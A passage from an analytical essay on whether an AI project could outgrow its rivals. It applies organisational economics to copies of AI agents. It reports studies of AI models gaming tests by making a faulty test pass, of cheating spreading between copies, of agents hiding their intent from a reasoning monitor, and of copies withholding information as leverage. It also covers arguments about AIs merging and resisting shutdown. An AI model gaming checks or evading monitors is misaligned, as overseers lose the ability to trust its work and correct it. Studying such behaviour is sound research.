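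This result bears on Marris and Mueller's dispute with their critics. An agent that can consult the original does not have to accept the errors in the previous summary. Human managers can do this too, but they rarely have the time or a complete record. An AI project could have both if it used more computing power. If the managers at each level of an eleven-level hierarchy read the full records of all the workers below them, they would read each worker's record ten times, which might be a manageable amount of computing. Complete records would also let the project check any agent's work later without warning, as in Calvo and Wellisz's favourable case.

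The agent at the top would still have too much to read. With ten subordinates per manager, an eleven-level hierarchy has ten billion workers. The project could divide the reading among many copies of the top agent, but the copies would then have to summarise their findings for one another. Exact copying therefore doesn't remove the second cause of Williamson's control loss, the limited attention of whoever is in charge. Summarising fewer times would reduce the loss of information, especially if each summary drew on the original records. Liu's experiment had only eight rounds to summarise, so it doesn't show how well this would work with billions of records.

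An AI project's human leaders can read far less than its agents can, so they would depend on summaries even if the agents shared information perfectly. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave volunteers either the original texts or versions that had passed through 100 steps. The volunteers rated the altered versions as more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from them. A project could therefore keep growing while its leaders lost track of what it was doing.

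## Conflicting goals inside an organisation, and among copies of an AI

A report can also fail to reach the top because someone deliberately withholds it. Suppose the manager of a battery factory learns in January that a new production line will never work. The line costs the company £2 million a month. If she reports the failure, she may lose her bonus or her job, so she calls it a delay and hopes to be transferred before anyone looks closely. Head office finds out in July, after spending another £12 million.

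The company could employ auditors for £3 million a year. If they discovered the failure in March, the company would waste only £4 million, but it would still be £7 million worse off than if the manager had told the truth in January. Agency costs include both the £4 million of damage and the £3 million spent on limiting it. Clearer instructions would not have helped, because the manager understood her instructions.

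The owner of a company of 50,000 can't easily see idle machines for herself, as she could in a workshop of ten, so she depends on reports from people who suffer if the news is bad. Williamson describes a subtler way of hiding bad news in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A division that makes parts only for its own company may no longer be worth keeping, but its managers don't want to abolish their own jobs. So they ask to replace one machine at a time, and each request looks reasonable because the rest of the plant is already there.

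### Why a large firm cannot copy small ones

Agency costs alone do not explain why firms stop growing, because small firms have dishonest managers too. A large firm could buy a hundred small ones, let each run as before, and give orders only when an order would help. It would do as well as the small firms when it left them alone, and better when it stepped in. If it kept buying, it would end up running everything. Williamson called this policy *selective intervention* and asked why it fails.

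The puzzle led Williamson to reject his own control-loss model as an explanation. In that model, the head ran the whole firm, with all important information going up and all orders coming down. A head who left most decisions to the divisions would send few orders, so few could go astray. Williamson also rejected Knight's suggestion that uncertainty limits what one manager can run. Joining two companies doesn't make the world less predictable, and the merged company can leave each decision at the level best able to make it.

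His own answer starts with a hypothetical takeover in which company A buys supplier B and keeps B's owner on as manager. A agrees to a formula for pricing B's parts, lets the manager keep B's profits, and promises to interfere only when a change would benefit the two businesses together. Because the manager keeps the profits but no longer owns the machines, he can gain by running them day and night, skipping maintenance and leaving before they break. A can pay for inspections, but B didn't have that expense when its manager owned the machines.

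The manager also has reason to worry, because A now controls B's accounts. It can lower the price it pays for B's parts, or charge B for a larger share of head-office costs, until the promised profits have disappeared. Suppose the manager could cut the cost of each part by £10, through work whose time and trouble he values at £6. If he owned B he would do it and gain £4, but as a manager he expects A to claim half the saving at the next price review, leaving him £5 for £6 of effort, so he does nothing. A would profit from promising him £7 of the saving, but he knows that once he had done the work, A would profit more from breaking the promise.

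Even an honest owner has this problem, because she cannot easily prove that she has left the accounts alone. Firms therefore tend to pay managers a salary and audit them. A salaried manager has less reason to wear out the machines or fear the accountants, and he adapts to new orders without haggling, but he also has less reason to look for the £10 saving. Williamson concluded that a large firm cannot have both the strong incentives of a small firm and the freedom to step in.

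Some New England manufacturers tried to combine them around 1900. They gave contractors floor space, machinery and materials inside the factory, and paid them by the piece. The contractors hired their own workers, but neglected the machines and regularly held back improvements until they had negotiated their next rate.

In 1980 the American conglomerate Tenneco, with almost 100,000 employees, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which had 1,200 and a reputation for aggressive exploration. Tenneco promised Houston's staff special pay and agreed to run the company as an independent subsidiary. But settling the pay took a long time, and a Tenneco vice-president said Tenneco had to apply the same standard of compensation to everyone. By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its management and 25% of its exploration staff, many of them to independent producers that offered a share in any oil they found.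 Tenneco could no longer keep Houston as a separate unit.

Williamson's examples are only suggestive, as he acknowledged. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, adds that most of the explanation concerns the cost of joining two firms, not of intervening in one. He also points out that Williamson's argument needs courts that enforce contracts between firms reasonably well. Where courts are unreliable, a promise from head office may be safer than a contract with another firm, so we should expect firms to do more of their work in-house.

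### The case that AI escapes

In Williamson's account, a manager causes problems because he cares about his own income. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the parts of an AI, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole system. Such a system could avoid a sizeable part of the inefficiency that agency problems cause in human organisations, and it would have no disgruntled staff to take secrets to a rival. But Bostrom expected these problems to limit an AI project for as long as humans ran it.

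In his 2019 essay on economies of scale, Dai instead imagined a company whose workers are all AIs that try to do what its chief executive wants. He argued that this company would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differing values, including office politics, the cost of auditing, and deals that fail because each side hides what it knows.

A simple sale illustrates the last of these. Suppose one company can make a component for £40 and another could use it to earn £60. If the seller is a monopolist and doesn't know what the component is worth to this buyer, it may ask £80 in the hope that others will pay. The sale then fails and £20 of value is lost. Asking the buyer what the component is worth would not help, since the buyer gains by naming a low figure. As Dai explained to Shah, copies of a single AI would have the same values, or nearly so, and could simply ask each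 other what the component is worth. Monopolies in different industries could then merge and supply each other at cost. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why one AI should not control the whole economy.

Shah objected that a large company's plan may be too complicated to explain even to loyal staff. Dai replied with what he called Hanson's "divisions" model, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This is the same idea as selective intervention. Loyal AI managers would remove Williamson's objections to it, because they would not wear out the machines to earn a bonus or need a credible promise of one.

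Shah then pointed out that divisions of one company don't compete with outside firms, so the company loses the information it could get from seeing which firms succeed at a division's work. He guessed that the loss was small. Dai answered that each division could keep its own profit-and-loss account, and that the company could close one that lost money. Shah had been imagining that each division would become the only supplier in its field, leaving nothing to replace it with, but he was not sure that this would happen. The loss of information may matter more than he guessed, because if copies of one model ran every division, they might all make the same mistake, and comparing their accounts would not reveal it.

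Dai still had a doubt, because Hanson had told him that even people with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly. Hanson said many other factors matter, but Dai could not find where he had listed them. The experiments with chains of honest agents suggest that control loss could be one.

Both men agreed that the argument fails for Drexler's specialised services, which could have agency problems with one another. Dai took this as a reason to expect competition to favour a single general AI.

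### Merging two AIs into one

Dai had an older and more radical idea, which concerns AIs that begin with different goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, observed that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade, and pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, and take on agency costs. Two AIs could build a third one to replace them both. If U₁ and U₂ are the AIs' utility functions, which give each possible outcome a score, the new AI would maximise a weighted average:

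U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

Suppose plan X scores 10 for the first AI and 2 for the second, plan Y scores 3 and 9, and plan Z scores 8 for both but requires each to hand its factories to the other. If the AIs remain separate, they might reject Z because each fears the other will betray it. A merged AI that gives both sets of goals equal weight would score X and Y at 6 and Z at 8. It would choose Z, and betrayal would not be a risk because there would be only one party. The original AIs need to check the merged AI only once, while they are building it, whereas a merged company has to keep monitoring its managers.

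Dai suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into one. A single AI could then become dominant without any project outgrowing its rivals. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he argued that a safe AI might be at a competitive disadvantage, because an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that does not.

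Today's models give little support to the proposal, because they have no separate list of scores that an engineer could take out and average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) makes this objection and compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. The AIs would also have to agree on w, and each would want a larger weight for its own goals. The argument for a merger depends on future developers building systems whose goals are easier to separate and inspect, which they might do.

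### Whether copies share goals

Copies of one model can have conflicting goals even though they start with the same weights, the numbers set by training. When a chess program plays a copy of itself, both have the goal "win", which means a different result for each side. Agents that aim to finish "my task" or satisfy "my user" could conflict in the same way, for instance if two copies with different customers needed the same computer chips. A goal such as "raise the project's total profit" would instead mean the same thing in every copy.

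Specialisation could also make copies' values diverge. Dai noticed this problem in a paper by Carl Shulman on emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. A company of emulations could give every job to copies of one person, who would share values but be poor at some of the work. Or it could pick the best person for each job and have staff with different values. Dai thought copies of an AI could specialise and probably keep the same values, though in 2019 he had no experiments to support this.

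Bostrom's argument requires an AI's parts to share the goals of the whole system, whatever those are, while Dai's requires them to share the goals of a particular person. Dai's argument therefore assumes that developers have largely solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A project could meet Bostrom's condition but not Dai's, in which case its copies would work together smoothly towards a goal that nobody had asked for.

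### Copies that withhold help

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents help one another when they lose nothing by helping. They divided 100 pieces of information among ten agents, all running the same model. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. In each of 20 rounds, an agent could ask others for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. A public directory showed which agents held each piece, and agents kept a copy of any piece they sent.

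Each agent earned revenue, R, only from the tasks it submitted, but was instructed to maximise the total, W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀. Sending a piece helped to raise W and left the sender's R unchanged, so even a selfish agent had no reason to refuse. A simple program that always asked for pieces, sent them and submitted tasks immediately completed 204 tasks on average.

The researchers ran eight models from 2025, then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system made all the requests, and agents had to decide whether to send what others needed. In the other, the system answered all the requests, so agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit. The table shows five of the models' output as a share of the simple program's output.

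| Model | Ordinary play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% when the system answered its requests, but its agents often withheld information. In 39% of their private notes, they wrote about withholding pieces of information or using them as leverage, and one called a piece "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. Such notes may be rationalisations rather than the real reasons for a choice, but here they matched what the agents did.

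Yadav and colleagues draw the same conclusion about o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, but on weaker evidence. Both models' output was much lower when requests were made for them automatically than in ordinary play, and unwillingness to share cannot explain that drop. The large number of requests may have confused them. In ordinary play, o3-mini sent about 95 truthful replies for every 100 requests, and its notes hardly ever mentioned withholding.

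So copies can fail to cooperate even when they have the same weights, the same instructions and nothing to gain. But Gemini's copies cooperated almost perfectly, so not all models fail this way. The title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less rests mainly on comparisons such as o3 with o3-mini. Across all eight models, capability barely correlated with output (0.16), and eight models are too few to settle the question.

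A small bonus also reduced the failure. Offering $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, still only half of what was possible. The dollars existed only in the game, so an AI project might be able to correct some bad incentives without paying real money, as a human firm would have to.

Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of agents to 20 and reported a sharp fall in efficiency, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the two figures appear to measure different things. The first is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the second matches total output divided by 400, roughly the maximum for 20 agents. Measured against the simple program both times, Gemini fell from 79% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%, while o3 went from 17% to 18%. DeepSeek-R1 did far worse, completing no more tasks with 20 agents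 than with ten. Some models showed diseconomies of scale at a very small size, but most of the declines were modest.

### Cheating that spreads between copies

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a failure more like the factory manager's. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

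Most of the 17 experiments used copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. A further experiment traced the rise to a single statement in the team's instructions that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

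Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, a copy of the model reviewed each submission and approved only one cheat out of 172. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the whole network moved to a new problem, no agents cheated.

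These results count against the idea that copies will behave alike because they are alike, since the same model was mostly honest or mostly dishonest depending on what it had just read. They also suggest that cheating could spread more widely among copies than among a human firm's employees. Employees differ in temperament and scruples, so one person's trick will tempt some colleagues and disgust others. Copies share their weaknesses, so a trick that tempts one may tempt nearly all of them.

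The experiments do not show that copies have conflicting private goals. Agents often cited the earlier acceptance as their reason, so many may have concluded that the project's managers approved of the shortcut. That would be a misunderstanding, which is closer to control loss than to an agency problem. Every task was a programming problem with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

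### The cost of watching AI workers

Dai listed auditing among the costs that loyal AI workers would remove, but an owner who isn't sure of their loyalty still has to audit them. Some of this auditing takes less work when the workers are copies, because they share weights and what an inspector learns about one is evidence about the others. If agents misbehave in one task out of 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, whether the project carries out a million tasks a day or a billion. A human firm learns much less from such a sample, because one clerk's honesty is weak evidence of another's.

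Rare misconduct is harder to find. If it occurs once in ten million tasks, a project that does a billion tasks a day has about 100 cases a day, and its inspectors need to sample 30 million tasks for the same 95% chance of seeing one. They also have to sample real work. Vaid's model cheated 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, so tests on single agents would have greatly understated how often it cheated.

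The project could use AI reviewers to check everything. If a check cost a tenth as much as the task, the overhead would be 10% at any size, which would make the project more expensive but would not stop it growing. A diseconomy of scale would appear if each agent were harder to check in a larger team, which could happen if reviewers had to trace who influenced whom. Ten agents that can all write to each other have 45 possible channels, while 256 agents have 32,640. With six neighbours each, as in Vaid's networks, 256 agents have only 768 channels, but they share less of what they learn.

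Honest colleagues can help detect cheating. Williamson thought that internal auditors get better help than outsiders because staff who took no part in a fraud don't want to share the blame for it. Warnings between AI agents also had a large effect, depending on their timing. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of Vaid's agents cheated if the record carried no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted.

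Punishing cheating can make it harder to detect. Vaid cites research by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read models' written reasoning and detect cheating. Once they made the monitor's output part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention, much as the factory manager does when threatened with dismissal.

### An AI manager and its human owners

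Even if the copies work together with perfect loyalty to the AI that runs the company, the human owners may have different goals. Shareholders already have this problem with human executives, and Williamson notes that shareholders tend to reassert control only when performance approaches or falls below some threshold. They also judge the company mostly by its overall results, so they can overlook a single division. They would have little reason to investigate an AI manager that met its profit targets, whatever else it was doing.

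Suspicious owners can replace a human executive with someone who has different habits and loyalties, but replacing one copy of a model with another would change nothing. The owners would need to retrain the model or buy a different one, and if the project had already outgrown its competitors, there might be no other model as good. This kind of agency problem would harm the owners without slowing the company down. It could leave a dominant project in place with nobody in charge, so it is a poor safeguard against dominance.

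Owners also disagree among themselves. Dai's argument works best for a single leader or a small, closely coordinated group, because somebody has to choose the AIs' goals. A listed company may have thousands of shareholders. An alliance of states has several governments, and each might try to steer the copies its own way or refuse to hand over control.

A dictator would have the least trouble with conflicting goals. Dai expected some countries to put all their productive resources under one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and to outcompete countries that refused. Shah agreed that military competition would push countries to do this, but doubted that economic efficiency alone would, because a country with a less efficient economy does not go out of business as a company does. Dai replied that such a country would still fall behind in resources and bargaining power. Shah thought the law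 would continue to restrain companies, and that the main reason for concern was the prospect of stable authoritarian government.

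## Local knowledge, prices and central decisions

A perfectly loyal employee may still know things that the company's leaders don't. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this was the main obstacle to running a whole economy from one office. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he accepted that a committee of experts might master all the relevant science, but argued that production also depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle.

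Such facts go out of date quickly, and statistics leave many of them out. A report that a region has 400 tonnes of coal may omit that half of it is wet and a broken bridge cuts off the rest. Hayek concluded that a central planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he can learn most of it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know what happened to the supply. They would do the same if a new use for tin had raised the price.

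Hayek was taking part in a long dispute over socialist planning. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that factories and machines would have no genuine prices unless they were privately owned, so planners could not tell which uses of them were wasteful. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Hayek answered that the board would never have the information it needed.

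An AI project could avoid part of Hayek's argument without sending any knowledge to the centre, by putting a copy of its model in every port and factory and letting each copy make the decisions there. The project would still own everything, so the argument is stronger against central decisions than against central ownership.

### A model of cafés and their headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask when a headquarters should own the local branches of a business. For example, a business might have two cafés, each with its own manager. A manager can put effort into things that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters can make similar efforts. The managers and headquarters then bargain over the earnings, and each party's share depends partly on what it could earn if the talks failed.

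A manager who owns her café could run it without headquarters, so learning local tastes improves her bargaining position as well as the café's earnings. If headquarters owns the café, she does not have that option and has less reason to learn local tastes. The model divides the earnings by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it would add across all the orders in which the parties could join. The two managers cannot team up without headquarters.

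Two numbers determine the result:

- λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy, is the value of that effort when she works alone, as a fraction of its value when she and headquarters run just her café together. It lies between 0 and 1.

If we count the value of her effort in that one-café partnership as 1, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λ/6 when headquarters owns both cafés and 1/6 + α/2 when she owns hers. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it is the owner, so central ownership creates more value whenever this condition holds, which is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first proposition. At α = 0.5, the condition holds if coordination makes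 her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable.

Their second proposition is a version of Hayek's argument. Suppose only a café's manager can hold its local knowledge, and the café is useless without that knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side, the other café adds nothing. Central ownership then weakens the managers' incentives without strengthening those of headquarters, so the managers should own the cafés.

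Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes much of this knowledge transferable. A model trained on transcripts of skilled employees at work can pick up habits the employees never wrote down, and sales records can reveal a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters may still have too much to think about. The third proposition covers N units, of which headquarters can process only K. If the units are alike, central ownership creates more value whenever:

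λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 units and α = 0.5, the second bracket comes to 1.51. If headquarters can process only 20 units (K = 20), N/K is 5, and central ownership is sure to win once λ exceeds about 7.6. If it can process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, because models can read hundreds of pages at once and find relevant facts in very large datasets.

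The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It compares only the managers' incentives, so central ownership could be better at a lower λ if headquarters' efforts matter a great deal.

The threshold of 7.6 also assumes that headquarters owns all 100 units, including 80 that it has no time to look at. The model compares only owning everything with owning nothing. If headquarters bought just the 20 units it could handle, the same formula would give a threshold of 1.55. On this reading, K limits how many units one owner should have, and an AI that raised K would allow larger firms. How much larger is unclear, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real industry.

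Local ownership helps in this model because people work harder when they have something of their own to fall back on. A loyal copy of an AI would make the same effort whoever owned the property. The model's main reason for local ownership would therefore not apply to a project staffed by such copies, although the project would still have to get knowledge to wherever it made decisions.

### What could keep decisions local

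Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several forces that work against central decision-making. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act before anyone on Earth can reply. Models trained on past data tend to do worst in rare cases, such as an unusual scan that an experienced radiologist would recognise. Contracts between machines would be incomplete too, so an agent facing something unforeseen may need the authority to deal with it. The law can also prevent central control by limiting mergers and the pooling of personal data, or by requiring a licensed human to make certain decisions.

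They expect the technical obstacles to matter less as AI improves, but think local decisions may have an advantage during turbulence. Hayek would have agreed, since he thought economic problems arose only from change. If advanced AI made technology and demand change faster, the centre's information would also go out of date faster.

Signal delay and unforeseen events are reasons to let an agent on the spot decide. But that agent could belong to the project, so neither would stop the project from growing. The law could stop its growth, as long as the project obeyed it.

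Rare cases might leave room for competitors. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, training a model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in unusual situations, and the model may give no sign that it can't handle them. Copies of one model would share these weaknesses, so a firm with a different model or experienced people could take the business that the copies handled badly.

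False reports have also misled central planners. In Maoist China, according to the same essay, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A project with its own agents and sensors in the fields could check such claims. But any people it still relied on for information could learn to write whatever made them look good to the AI reading their reports.

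### Evidence from shops

Much of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence that centralisation is already under way comes from American retailing. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a computer system that forecast how many customers each shop would have and told staff when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to head office by satellite in 1987, and managers there came to decide what each shop stocked and how much of it.

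Over much the same period, the share of American retail spending that went to small retailers, those with fewer than 100 employees, fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

The two company histories are good evidence that a head office can acquire knowledge that used to belong to a shopkeeper. The spending figures are weaker evidence, because they show who owns the shops but not who makes the decisions. Large chains also buy in bulk at lower prices, so they might have beaten small shops even if every manager had run her own branch. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that firms that invested more in information technology grew larger. This supports their explanation, although successful firms can also afford more computers. Most of these changes happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that the trends are "not necessarily predictive".

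Walmart's history also shows that a company can centralise decisions without taking over its suppliers. Head office took control of the shelves and could know exactly how much soap each town bought, but it still negotiated with manufacturers for the goods.

### A firm that learns from its copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a version of Google in which every worker is an AI. At the real company, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees only filtered reports on what some 200,000 employees are doing. In Patel's scenario, an AI in Pichai's position could run as many copies of itself as the company had chips for, and these copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers.

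Patel imagines a larger central AI, "mega-Sundar", that would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned. The copies could write summaries for it or share their internal numerical representations, or engineers could edit its weights directly. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for this central AI, because a single good strategic decision could be worth billions. He is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right.

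This kind of learning suits lessons that stay useful. If a copy in Leeds discovers a better way to calm angry customers, every other copy can use it next week. But knowing that a lorry is leaving Leeds half empty at noon is worthless by the evening. Either the copy in Leeds has to act on it, or the centre has to be monitoring Leeds at the time. Patel expects almost no miscommunication between copies, but in the experiments with chains of agents, repeated summaries lost a lot of information. Copies might lose less by sharing internal representations directly, but those experiments did not test this.

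Patel draws on the writer Gwern Branwen to explain why human firms have never grown like this. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern observes that evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and bad ones go bankrupt, but good ones cannot copy themselves. A new company set up by a successful one may have none of its parent's strengths, because those depended on particular people. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* likewise notes that chief executives cannot split into two copies, as bacteria do.

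An AI company could copy its whole staff, with everything they had learned, and set them to work in another industry. If Gwern is right, a handicap that affects human firms of every size is part of the reason no firm in history has become dominant, and AI would remove that handicap. The company would still need new factories, customers and permits, which it could not copy.

Gwern's other argument gives more support to the view that one firm could not run everything. A planner inside a company works towards internal targets, such as the number of daily users, and these can stop reflecting anything of value. He compares this with a DeepMind project that trained agents to play capture-the-flag in a video game. Agents learned quickly from the points they scored, but an agent could score many points while its team lost. The researchers therefore kept a population of 30 agents and regularly replaced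 the weaker ones with altered versions of those that won more matches.

Agents trained to win learned slowly, because a single result had to reflect thousands of decisions, but they could not win by being good at the wrong thing. Profit and bankruptcy test companies in the same way. Patel accepts this argument, so he doesn't think one giant firm would inevitably take over the economy. A firm that grew too large might lose touch with the market.

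### Planning without outside prices

Large companies plan internally, but they use prices from outside. A carmaker that owns a steelworks can look up the price of steel and use it to judge whether the steelworks is worth keeping. If the carmaker bought every other steel producer, there would be no outside price to look up.

An AI project could calculate an internal price for a resource instead of relying on a market price. Suppose the project owns all the tin in the world and has 100 tonnes to use this year. Its solder works, can factory and pewter workshop could each use 40 tonnes. A tonne is worth £50,000 to the solder works, £30,000 to the can factory and £20,000 to the workshop. The solder works and the can factory therefore get 40 tonnes each, and the workshop gets the remaining 20. One more tonne would go to the workshop, where it would be worth £20,000, so that is the internal price.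 The project should reject any new use of tin that is worth less than that per tonne.

If a mine closes and only 70 tonnes are left, the workshop gets nothing, the can factory runs short, and the internal price rises to £30,000. An engineer designing a new product needs only that price, as a manufacturer does in Hayek's market.

Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the facts would plan with numbers like these, but objected that nobody has all the facts. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had written that when consumers value the things they buy, they also value the materials and machines that make them. Hayek replied that the second valuation would follow from the first only for a mind that also knew all the conditions of supply.

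An AI project might come much closer to being such a mind than any planning board. Gwern notes that companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables. Dai points out that loyal copies would also tell each other honestly what the tin was worth to them.

The project would still have to find out what people want. As long as people spent their own money, the project could learn this from what they bought. If a government project allocated goods instead, somebody would have to decide how much each use was worth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites America's War Production Board, which had to weigh military goals against civilian needs, and argues that no optimisation method can settle such a choice.

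Even with paying customers, the project would be unable to compare itself with outside firms, a comparison Shah mentioned to Dai. It might learn from its sales that people would rather pay £2 for a loaf than go without bread, but not that another baker could make the loaf for £1. Patel suggests that a firm could make its departments compete for money and computing power, but departments run by copies of one model might all overlook the cheaper recipe.

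A growing project would run short of outside prices only at a late stage. If it produced a tenth of world output, it could take most of its prices from the other nine-tenths. By the time outside prices were scarce across the economy, the project would already be dominant in the sense of controlling most production. It might then waste a great deal without failing, because competitors could exploit the waste only if the project let them. Even Sears, a retailer with plenty of competitors, took decades to decline. The loss of prices is therefore more likely to make a dominant project inefficient than to stop one from emerging.

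### Cheaper dealing between firms

AI could also make it easier to do without large firms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), point out that AI agents could very cheaply do most of the tasks that create transaction costs. A person looking for a holiday rental might contact three owners, while an agent could bargain with hundreds at once and start more than a year ahead. If agents did the same for companies, companies could buy many things they now find simpler to make themselves.

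Unlike *The Headless Firm*, Shahidi and colleagues do not predict that firms will shrink, though they expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy. Their analysis leaves out superintelligent AI. They also expect agents to create new costs. Employers receive too many applications to read when applying takes almost no effort, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not.

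In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. He argues that much of the unwritten knowledge in a franchise, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while a manual already sets out many of the local manager's tasks. AI could therefore give a café owner the skills of headquarters and let her leave the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well as teams without it. He also notes that Amazon's marketplace and the shop-building service Shopify let millions of small sellers use sophisticated tools while making their own business decisions.

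Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede in their paper that knowledge could also flow outwards from the centre, but they think central control would still prevail where coordination matters enough. In their conference slides, they answer that AI may strengthen the periphery as much as the centre, but that single agents have been outperforming complicated teams of agents. That reply misses Goldfarb's point, because a thousand café owners could each use one very good agent and still remain separate firms.

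Goldfarb's argument depends on the café owners having access to good models. He expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, especially if several developers compete or release their models openly. A project trying to dominate could keep its best model for itself. Companies that run online marketplaces could also hold the process back. Rothschild warns in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that they could restrict how agents communicate, which would make it harder for customers to leave and preserve the companies' market power.

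As with the telephone, cheaper trade need not shrink firms if management becomes cheaper too. In the earlier example, making the £100 part in-house added £8 to company A's costs, while contracting with a supplier added £5. If AI halved both extra costs, A would still buy the part. If AI cut the in-house cost to £2 but the contracting cost only to £2.50, A would take over the supplier. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in July 2026 that better communication has always reduced both kinds of cost, and that firms and states have so far grown larger as a result.

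Takeovers can also change the cost of trading. Friedman argues in *Postscript to Coase* that dealing through a market is cheaper when there are many buyers and sellers. If one supplier asks too much, another can undercut it, and past sales show roughly what a fair price is. A buyer with only one supplier may bargain for months and still not reach a deal. An AI project that bought nine of its ten suppliers would therefore find the tenth harder to deal with, and would have more reason to buy that one too.

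## What happens when more AI agents work on one task

An AI project that does its own work has to divide it among its agents and then fit the results together. The American computer scientist Frederick Brooks wrote the best-known account of this problem, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), after managing software development for IBM's System/360 computers. He observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because someone has to train the newcomers and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Each pair of people may need to talk, and a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

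Suppose each pair's conversations take up 1% of both people's time. In a team of 50, everyone spends 49% of the day talking, so the team gets as much done as 25.5 people who never talk. No larger team gets more done. With 75 members, output falls to the equivalent of 19.5 people, and with 101 nobody has any time to work. If conversations took half as long, the best size would be about 100.

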